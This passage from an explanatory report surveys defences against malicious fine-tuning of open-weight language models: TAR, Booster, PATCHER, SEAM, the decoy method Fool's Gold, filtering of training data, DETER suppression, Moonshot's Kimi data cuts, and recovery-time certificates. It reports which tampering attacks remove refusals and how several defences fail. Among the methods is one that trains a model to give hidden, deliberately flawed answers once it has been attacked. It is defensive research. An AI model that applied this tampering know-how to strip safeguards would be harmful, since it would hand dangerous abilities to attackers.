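2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would leave it safer.
4. Train the original to stay useful as well, then discard the copy and start again.

The idea comes from meta-learning, which usually means searching for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. A defender instead wants starting weights that make the model learn harmful tasks slowly or badly.

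### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ. It is safest at θ = 1, and its loss is the squared distance from that point. The attacker's training pulls θ towards 0, where the model is most harmful. The developer simulates an attack of eight steps, each of which lowers θ by 0.1, or 0.8 in total. After ordinary safety training, the model starts at 1 and ends the attack at 0.2, with a loss of 0.64.

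To harden the model, the developer gives equal weight to the loss before and after the attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-0.8-1)^2$$

The first term is smallest at θ = 1 and the second at θ = 1.8, so their sum is smallest halfway between, at θ = 1.4. The attack now leaves the model at 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the loss after the attack falls from 0.64 to 0.16. However, the released model's loss before any attack rises from 0 to 0.16.

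But the attacker does not have to stop after eight steps:

| Attack steps | Ordinary safety training | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attacker needs four more steps to fine-tune the hardened model, but both models reach the same result. The value of such a delay depends on the price of each step, which Casper and colleagues consider very low.

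With billions of parameters, hardening can do more than move the starting point of the attacker's training. It may find a region where harmful training makes almost no progress for hundreds of steps, and some methods reshape the curvature of the loss for this purpose. However, this only increases the number of steps the attacker needs, unless the method also makes the fine-tuned model less useful to them. SEAM and a deception method called Fool's Gold try to do this, while TAR, Booster, AntiDote and PATCHER only add steps.

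### TAR's two loops

Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in 2024. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, mainly to keep the model from providing expert knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

TAR first installs an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text. An inner loop then plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. An outer loop plays the defender and updates the starting weights, 750 times in all. The outer loop minimizes

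$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights that the inner loop produces from θ, and 𝔼 averages over a collection of simulated attacks, A_train. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is high when the attacked model has regained the hazardous ability. L_retain, which protects usefulness, is the usual next-word loss on harmless text plus a penalty for moving the model's internal activations on that text from their values before the loops began. The two λ values weight these losses, and the main biosecurity experiments gave tamper resistance four times the weight of retention.

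Tamirisa and colleagues found that L_TR worked better when it rewarded high entropy than when it rewarded keeping the attacker's training loss high. With the high-loss version, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell back, so the attack still succeeded. High entropy means that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words. With the entropy version, hazardous text stayed unpredictable throughout the simulated attack. For the version of TAR that protects refusals, L_TR instead measures whether the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful reply.

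To compute the exact effect of changing θ in the outer loop, the developer would have to trace how the change alters every later step of the attack, which takes too much computation for a large model. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights. This is an approximation in a real model, but it is exact in the one-parameter example because the attack there shifts θ by −0.8 wherever it starts.

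Tamirisa and colleagues tested the TAR model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the model protected by the best earlier method had recovered to 61.3%. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the attacked TAR models scored within four percentage points of guessing. But TAR also lowered scores on harmless, unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

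The results for refusals were weaker. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the original model. The score for ordinary conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected two mistakes. Their supposedly harmless training data had contained a lot of hazardous material, which left the first models vulnerable to simple prompting. A fault in a software library had also made the test attacks reuse data orders from the simulated attacks, so the test attacks were not fully held out. After they fixed the fault, the protection still held for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps it depended on how the attacker shuffled the data.

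Another of their experiments shows how much TAR's protection depends on which attacks it trains on. Early versions failed against attackers who trained the model on harmless text and then on biosecurity text. Adding a short version of this attack to A_train cut these attackers' score from 58.7% to 29.7%. So a developer can patch a weakness before release, but only if somebody has already thought of the attack.

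### Making the simulated attack cheaper or stronger

Simulating 64 steps of fine-tuning for every update is expensive. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, cut the simulation to a single step. Their method minimizes

$$f(\theta)+\lambda\left(h(\theta)-h\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right)$$

where *f* is the loss on safe replies, *h* is the loss on harmful replies and ρ is the length of the simulated step. The bracket measures how much one step of harmful training would lower *h*, so Booster looks for weights from which that step achieves little. Huang and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, where harmful examples may be mixed in with ordinary ones.

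AntiDote (2025) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second network that learns to generate harmful LoRA corrections directly. The defender and this network train alternately, which makes AntiDote the closest of these methods to self-play.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, from June 2026, goes in the other direction. Its method, PATCHER, simulates a long attack on all the weights and spreads the cost over many defence steps. Each round begins with 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning. PATCHER then subtracts the starting weights from the attacked weights to get the total displacement δ, and takes 1,000 defence steps that all use the same δ. The loss for those steps is

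$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\alpha\,L(\theta+\delta,D_{\text{safe}})+(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,D_{\text{safe}})$$

D_safe is a set of harmful prompts paired with safe replies, and *L* is the usual training loss on those replies. The first term trains the model to give the safe reply even with the attack added to its weights. The second trains it to do so with the weights the lab will release, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

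With α = 0.5, this is the loss from the one-parameter example. Setting α to 1 in that example would put θ at 1.8, which is ideal after the attack but poor before it. Similarly, real models in the PATCHER experiments sometimes became incoherent at α = 1.

Because δ is reused, fifteen rounds need only 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defence steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps.

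### What PATCHER's two error bounds mean

Like TAR, PATCHER takes the shortcut of treating the attack as a fixed displacement. Its developers prove two bounds on the resulting error, defined as the gap between the update direction PATCHER uses and the ideal direction, relative to the size of the ideal direction.

The first bound concerns the length of the simulated attack. It has two parts, both proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One part grows with the length of the real attack, and a longer simulation does not reduce it. The other grows with the number of steps the real attack runs beyond the simulated one, and it disappears when the two are equally long. The bound therefore supports simulating attacks about as long as the ones the developer expects.

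The second bound limits the extra error from reusing δ. As the defender moves away from the weights at which it computed δ, the displacement a real attack would cause changes. If the attacker's steps in the one-parameter example shrank as θ approached 0, as they do in ordinary gradient descent, an attack that took the model from 1 to 0.2 would take it from 1.4 to 0.28. The true displacement would then be −1.12, and the old δ of −0.8 would understate how far the attack moves the model. According to the bound, this error grows with the length of the attack and the number of times the defender reuses δ, but it is multiplied by the square of the learning rate. Since learning rates are tiny, moderate reuse should do little harm.

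The experiments partly support this. In one test, later attacks succeeded on 18.2% of prompts when PATCHER refreshed δ every 1,000 defence steps, as in the main experiments. That fell to 11.0% with a refresh every 500 steps and 8.8% with one every 200. The main results therefore understate what PATCHER can do for a developer willing to use more compute to run attacks more often.

Both bounds assume that the simulated attack uses the same data and learning rate as the real one. They also limit only the error in the training direction, not how harmful the model can become after an attack.

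### How PATCHER handles unfamiliar data

The main tests of PATCHER used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and school maths problems. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Here, that rate is the percentage of 250 test prompts that drew a reply another language model judged fully harmful. The columns differ only in where the attacker's harmful examples came from.

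| Training before release | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's simulated attacks also used BeaverTails. The test attack in the first column used different examples from the same collection, so it did not test PATCHER against a new kind of data. Some of the same researchers created PKU-SafeRLHF, and most of the protection carried over to attacks with that data. Against Toxic-DPO, PATCHER's lead over ordinary safety training shrank from 38 points to 5, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Its lead was about 10 and 14 points on two other sets of test prompts, so some of the protection did transfer.

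An attacker chooses the data after release and can try several datasets, so 71.4% is a better guide than 18.2% for someone deciding whether to publish the model. PATCHER learned to resist weight changes like the ones it simulated, but Toxic-DPO seems to push the weights in a different direction.

Changing the attacker's training method had a similar effect, even when the attacker used BeaverTails. With a higher learning rate, attacks succeeded on an average of 64.4% of prompts against PATCHER and 79.9% against ordinary safety training. When the attacker trained the model to prefer harmful replies over refusals before the usual fine-tuning, PATCHER did 2 points better than ordinary training in one version of the attack and 1 point worse in the other. The PATCHER paper suggests simulating attacks with a wider range of learning rates and losses.

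The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends heavily on the judge. After the BeaverTails attack, the main judge, Qwen3-Max, put its average lead over ordinary safety training at about 30 points across three sets of prompts. Four other models judged the same comparison and also put PATCHER ahead, but by only 3 to 6 points, mostly because they rated far fewer of the ordinary model's replies as fully harmful. A student's labels agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max's, but no such check was reported for the other four.

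TAR's poor results also need a caveat, because the tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B started from a model without safety training, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a model that already refused harmful requests. On Llama3-8B, PATCHER's developers used the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, and it did better than ordinary safety training on two of the three sets of prompts and worse on the third. Hossain and colleagues built a common benchmark for independent retests partly because of such differences.

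PATCHER seems to reduce a model's usefulness less than TAR did in its original tests. After an attack that mixed harmful examples with general instructions, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on a broad knowledge test, against 35.7% for the ordinary model. The loss may be greater for people who customize the model with LoRA, which needs less compute than fine-tuning all the weights. The PATCHER model reached 29.6% on maths problems when the user fine-tuned all its weights, but only 17% to 20% with LoRA at the same learning rate. PATCHER's developers suspect that a model trained to resist small weight changes also resists useful ones. Hardening can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary model scored only 16% with LoRA.

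Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. Running the attack and the defence in parallel reduced this to 1.55 times, but used 2.6 times the memory. On the largest model tested, which had 8 billion parameters, the BeaverTails attack succeeded on 56.4% of AdvBench prompts despite PATCHER, compared with 90.7% after ordinary training.

### SEAM: making harmful training destroy the model

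*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a training method meant to make a model lose its other abilities if an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful material.

It works through the directions of two gradients. Let *g_a* be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and *g_b* the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's step moves the weights by −η*g_a*, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on ordinary tasks by

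$$-\eta\; g_a\cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the attacker's step slightly lowers the loss on ordinary tasks. If they point in opposite directions, the dot product is negative and every step towards harmful ability raises that loss.

SEAM's full loss has three terms:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{ul}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{up}}(\theta)+\beta\,\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

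The cosine runs from −1, when the gradients are exactly opposed, to 1, when they are aligned. Minimizing it pushes the gradients toward opposition, so that an attacker's fine-tuning damages the model. The unlearning term, L_ul, falls as the model gets worse at producing harmful replies. The attacker then has to train for longer, which does more damage. A logarithm keeps this term from overwhelming the other two. The third term, L_up, trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts, which also keeps it stable. Computing the cosine's gradient exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates it by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

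Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn. Without L_up, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing before any attack. When they removed the cosine term, attacks left general ability almost intact, so that term makes the model destroy itself when attacked.

With all three terms, SEAM only slightly lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests before any attack, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected model on harmful examples at different strengths. Weak attacks did not make it harmful, while strong ones pushed its general score below 30% and made its replies uninformative. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score, an average rating from an automatic classifier, exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. No attack in their main series met both conditions.

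Two other tests came closer to producing a compromised model. When harmful examples made up 20% of otherwise harmless training data, the model did not collapse and its general score stayed at 50.8%. Its harmfulness reached 9.5%, just under the limit, compared with 76.6% for an undefended model. In the other test, SEAM trained on half of the categories of harm and the attacker used the other half. The weakest attack produced a harmfulness of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, which narrowly meets the paper's definition of a compromised model.

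Self-destruction therefore hinders an attacker who trains hard on purely harmful data more than one who takes care to preserve the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues tested some attacks that try to preserve those abilities, but left stronger ones to future work. Self-destruction can also affect innocent users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a TAR model on data containing a little hazardous text may make it perform poorly, and SEAM is designed to produce that effect.

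*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that two defences of this family, TAR and SEAM, also failed against simpler tampering that involves no fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes more broadly that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against at least some of the changes an attacker can make to a model. If an attacker can always remove the refusals, the remaining options are to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering its training data, or to make what the attacker extracts unreliable.

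### Letting the attack succeed and corrupting the answers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) takes the second option. Russinovich assumes that an attacker will remove the model's refusals by abliteration, and trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers once they are gone. The released model should still refuse as before. Nothing marks the wrong answers as wrong, and acting on one in chemistry or biology wastes time and money. Russinovich aims to make the attacked model untrustworthy as a whole, even if some of its answers are correct.

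The training again simulates the attack. If A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated abliteration, the first stage minimizes

$$L_{\text{decoy}}(A(\theta))+L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)+2\,L_{\text{KL}}(\theta)$$

The first term trains the attacked model to produce decoys, which are plausible answers with one critical detail falsified. The second preserves the released model's refusals. The third penalizes any change in the released model's predictions on harmless prompts. In later rounds, Russinovich attacks the current model, samples its answers and trains the attacked version to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

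A small experiment tested whether behaviour can stay hidden until an attack. Russinovich trained one model to produce a harmless marker phrase under simulated attack, and another to produce it through ordinary training. The first model gave the phrase in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards, while the second gave it in 78.31% before and 0.14% afterwards. Simulating the attack during training therefore ties the behaviour to the attacked state.

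Russinovich then applied the full method to eight open-weight models, and seven met the targets set in advance. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers to hazardous requests outside the training set contained a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. The main judge was another language model, GPT-4.1.

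The decoys also survived some fine-tuning. In tests on Qwen3-14B, an attacker used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, without checking whether its answers were true. Between 53% and 63% of the answers still had fatal flaws, compared with 7% to 8% without the defence. A confident decoy looks like full compliance, so this kind of training does not penalise it.

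Attackers with other resources did better. Combining 64 answers to the same request recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on hazardous answers from an outside source cut its share of fatally flawed answers from 83.4% to 29.5%. The fine-tuned model got 38% of the critical details right, the same as an undefended model given the same training. The defence works best against people who have no other source of information and cannot check what the model tells them.

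The method also works only if no clean copy of the model is public, and it does nothing against jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. Most models kept their ordinary abilities, although gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values for harmless laboratory protocols about 5 percentage points more often, even without an attack.

The most serious objection is that a wrong answer about a dangerous procedure may still be dangerous. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs could have made the hazard worse, compared with 1.3% of undefended models' own wrong answers. Someone who downloads a modified copy without knowing its history could also receive confident falsehoods. Russinovich says that developers would have to disclose the defence and that building decoys that reliably fail safely is an unsolved problem.

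## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Hardening and decoys both start from a model that already has dangerous knowledge, but a developer can also try to release a model without it. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and the safety organization Concordia AI argue in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this protection is unusually durable, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned.

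### Why ignorance outlasts refusal

Safety training mostly changes whether a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, so a little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

Suppose a model knows 1,000 dangerous facts and has learned to refuse every question about them. Because the refusals depend on much the same internal signal, training the model on ten examples of compliance may be enough to expose all 1,000 facts. If the model never learned the facts, training it on ten examples teaches it roughly ten of them, and the attacker has to find and supply the other 990. An attacker who already has all that material has less need of the model.

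Developers can remove a subject from a model at three stages. Unlearning tries to erase it from a finished model. Filtering takes the relevant text out of the training data. Suppression trains the model to do badly on the subject while it learns everything else.

A common unlearning method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. It changes *h*, the internal numbers that the model computes at one of its layers, by minimizing

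$$\lVert h_{\theta}(x_{\text{bad}})-v\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_{\theta}(x_{\text{ok}})-h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{ok}})\rVert^2$$

Here *v* is a fixed random vector, θ₀ is the original model's weights and α sets the balance between the terms. The first term pushes the model's representation of hazardous text towards *v*, which carries no meaningful information for later layers to use. The second keeps the representation of ordinary text as it was.

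After unlearning, a model answers hazardous questions badly, but the knowledge may still be there. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples cannot have taught the model the missing facts, so unlearning must have hidden those facts without erasing them.

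### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They targeted facts about biology that are harmless in themselves but closely related to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Their full filter has two stages:

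1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 91% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern, and they stay in the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the remaining 9% and scores each one for hazardous content. Documents above a set score are dropped.

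Because the cheap keyword search clears most documents, the second stage used only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removes every document the keyword search flags. The strict filter removed 9.36% of the smaller, selected set of documents used in the last part of training, and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%. The second stage cleared almost half of the flagged documents, which suggests that the strict filter removes a lot of harmless text.

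The researchers trained every model on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), repeating some documents for the filtered models to reach that total. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They had trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the public version. Filtering suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as the best safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

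The difference was larger under attack. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. It is also 20 times as long as most of the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues ran against TAR. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, which they considered too expensive and delicate to train, so their experiments do not directly compare filtering with that kind of hardening.

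The longest attack used only about 0.05% as many tokens as pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. An attacker with suitable text and a modest computing budget could train on more. The models were also fairly weak and had not been trained as chatbots. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn, but these experiments could not show whether it would.

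Filtering has practical drawbacks that hardening avoids. A developer has to choose the forbidden subjects before training begins and cannot apply the method to an existing model. If the filter misses something important, the developer may have to train the model again.

### When the knowledge comes back through the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had retrieved it. This helps an attacker who can find a technical document but can't understand it. Anyone running a published model can connect it to any source they like.

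Circuit breaking partly fills this gap. It trains small corrections at several layers so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. This is meant to disrupt the model's processing of such text, even when it comes from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking and filtering complement each other, since filtering resists fine-tuning better and circuit breaking helps when the information is in the prompt.

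However, none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the documents.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filter also misses some of the text it should remove, and the model learns from it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore use some of the removed text as negative examples. They chose medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because even small models can learn a measurable amount of it. They used biology, the subject closest to medicine, to check for damage to related knowledge.

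Their method has four steps:

1. A classifier ranks the documents in a large collection of educational web pages by how medical they are.
2. The developer removes the most medical documents until 20% of the collection's tokens are gone.
3. The top part of the removed text, equal to 5% of the collection, becomes the suppression set.
4. The model trains on the remaining 80% as usual, but after every 50 steps it takes one step that makes it worse at predicting text from the suppression set.

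Leaving out some details of the optimizer, the two kinds of step are

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta;\ \text{kept text})$$

$$\text{suppression:}\quad \theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla L(\theta;\ \text{medical text})$$

where η is the learning rate. The minus sign lowers the loss on ordinary text, and the plus sign raises it on medical text. The multiplier *c* makes each suppression step larger. It was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. One extra step in every 50 adds only about 2% to the number of training steps.

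Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They compared DETER with three other methods, including document filtering alone (steps 1 and 2) and RMU applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

The third was token filtering, a method from Rathi and Radford (2026) that removes words instead of whole documents. For example, an article about a football club may contain a paragraph about a player's surgery. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, but a token filter can replace the medical words with a placeholder and keep the rest. The model is not trained to predict the hidden words.

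To attack each model, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned it on biomedical papers from PubMed. They counted the tokens it needed before it could predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached that level fastest. The table gives this recovery time in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
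|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, an attacker needs about 20 times as many tokens to undo DETER as to undo document filtering alone. RMU adds little at any size.

Before the attack, RMU looked better than DETER at the two largest sizes because it made the model worse at medical questions. But the RMU models recovered with about a tenth of the fine-tuning that the DETER models needed, or less. A developer who tested only the released weights would therefore have chosen RMU, the less durable method.

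Glarou and Jaggi found the same pattern when they varied DETER. An optimizer uses running statistics about past gradients to shape each new step. When ordinary training and suppression shared these statistics, medical knowledge seemed far more suppressed at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra suppression disappeared within the first few steps of the attack. Sharing also damaged the model's knowledge of biology much more, so the researchers kept the statistics separate in their main experiments.

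### What 2 million tokens amount to

Recovery still takes little data and computation in absolute terms. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or about 15 long books. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this attack needs about 13 million billion operations. One modern data-centre chip can do that in around a minute.

The largest model was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens. The attack on DETER needs 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of that, and the attack on document filtering needs about 0.0005%. Glarou and Jaggi state that every method they tested failed within the attack budget.

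They also report that DETER's protection grows with model size. This is true of the number of tokens needed to undo it, which grew about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. But the pretraining data grew about ninefold, so the tokens needed fell from about 0.017% of that data to 0.010%, with ups and downs in between. The gentler suppression in the largest model may explain part of this drop. Still, the results don't show that undoing DETER takes a larger share of pretraining as models grow.

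In this experiment, 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning undid document filtering, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 300 million. The two experiments probably measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but to answer questions about virology it has to learn particular facts. The two recovery times therefore cannot be compared directly, and neither predicts how long a filter would protect a different subject. Researchers also dispute whether filtering itself slows relearning.

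The medical questions test knowledge closer to what an attacker would want. In longer attacks on the two largest models, up to 0.08% of pretraining, the DETER models stayed worse at these questions than models with document filtering alone. But by the end they were no worse than the models with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining suppression with token filtering but have not yet tried the combination.

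### What suppression costs the model

DETER damaged the largest model's knowledge of biology less than token filtering or RMU did, but more than document filtering did. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to three kinds of question, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data. A good method has a high number for medicine and low numbers for the other two.

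| Method, 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

In the smallest model, DETER harmed performance on biology more than any other method did. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that small models use much the same internal features for medicine and biology, so suppressing one disrupts the other. They suspect that larger models separate the two subjects earlier in training.

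This may also explain why the timing of suppression matters. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting it 60% of the way through pretraining raised the recovery time from 13.5 to 16 times that of document filtering, but also did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, did not compare DETER with TAR, and have not tested it on a hazardous subject or on models as large as the ones companies publish. The only attack they tested was fine-tuning on medical papers, so the experiments don't show how well DETER would resist other kinds of tampering or medical text supplied in the prompt.

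### Kimi K3.1 Pro and skills that overlap

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried data removal on a far larger model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the open-weight model Kimi K3 with much more post-training (training after pretraining). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 2,000 times as many as the largest DETER model.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's report that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, the company removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

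Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

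Moonshot's data cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still improved on K3 by 47.7 percentage points, compared with 57.2 for the uncut version, so it kept about five-sixths of the gain. Most of the new hacking ability therefore did not depend on the removed data.

This is not surprising for a skill like hacking. Glarou and Jaggi define the abilities they want to suppress as those a model can acquire only from data on the target subject. Particular facts about a virus fit that definition fairly well. Exploiting a software flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, working out how it handles memory, and testing and correcting an idea, and ordinary programming teaches all of this. Moonshot's test also supplies the source code and a hint, so the model needs less specialist knowledge.

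The result is weaker evidence about filtering a whole training run. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and the cuts covered only later stages, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filtering from the start of pretraining might have done more. The uncut version also scored close to the top of the scale, where a test can understate differences between models. The comparison does not measure how quickly an attacker could restore the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning. Measuring that would require a worst-case test before release.

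Outside testing confirms that the model is still highly capable. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest range.

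According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what AI can do in hacking. It did not promise to make the model harmless. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and AISI's comparison with a model from June is consistent with that. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. By the company's own figures, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so on this measure attackers already had a slightly better free model.

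Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers to find flaws, so a developer can remove only so much before the model becomes less useful to defenders. To lower the 81% much further, Moonshot would probably have to remove some of the general coding data too, and coding is one of the main abilities it advertises for the model.

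## What theory can and cannot guarantee about slow relearning

TAR held for 500 steps of fine-tuning in most of its developers' tests, and models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000. These results cover only the attacks that researchers ran, and an attacker can choose a different one. A lab about to publish weights would rather have a proof that no attack of a certain kind can restore a dangerous ability in fewer than a given number of steps. Theorists have worked out much of what such a proof would require, but so far they have mostly shown why one is hard to get.

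### Recovery time and certificates

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time for one attack procedure at a time. A procedure *a* fixes which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the size of the steps and the way the attacker draws training examples. Starting from the released weights θ, it produces new weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The recovery time is

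$$\tau(\theta;a)=\min\{\,t:\ \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Here *L* is the attacker's loss on the harmful training data, ε is the loss at which the attack counts as a success, and 𝔼 is the average over random factors such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls to ε, the recovery time is infinite.

A *certificate* is a lower bound on recovery time that holds for every attack in a stated family *A*:

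$$B(\theta)\ \le\ \min_{a\in A}\ \tau(\theta;a)$$

The developer must be able to calculate *B* from the released model, because experiments cannot establish it. An attack that succeeds in 66 steps shows only that the minimum is 66 or less. If an attack fails after 510 steps, another attack in *A* might still succeed in fewer.

Simple certificates do exist. If all weights within a distance *d* of the released ones have a loss above ε, and each step of the attack moves the weights by at most *s*, then recovery takes at least *d*/*s* steps. In the one-parameter example of hardening, *d* was 1.4 and *s* was 0.1, so the attack needed 14 steps. But an attacker who doubles the step length needs only seven, and the developer cannot limit the step length on someone else's computer. For a real model, the developer would also have to prove that no harmful weights lie closer than *d*, in a space with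 billions of dimensions.

### Why curvature sets the speed

The simplest loss that shows what governs training speed is a quadratic:

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^2$$

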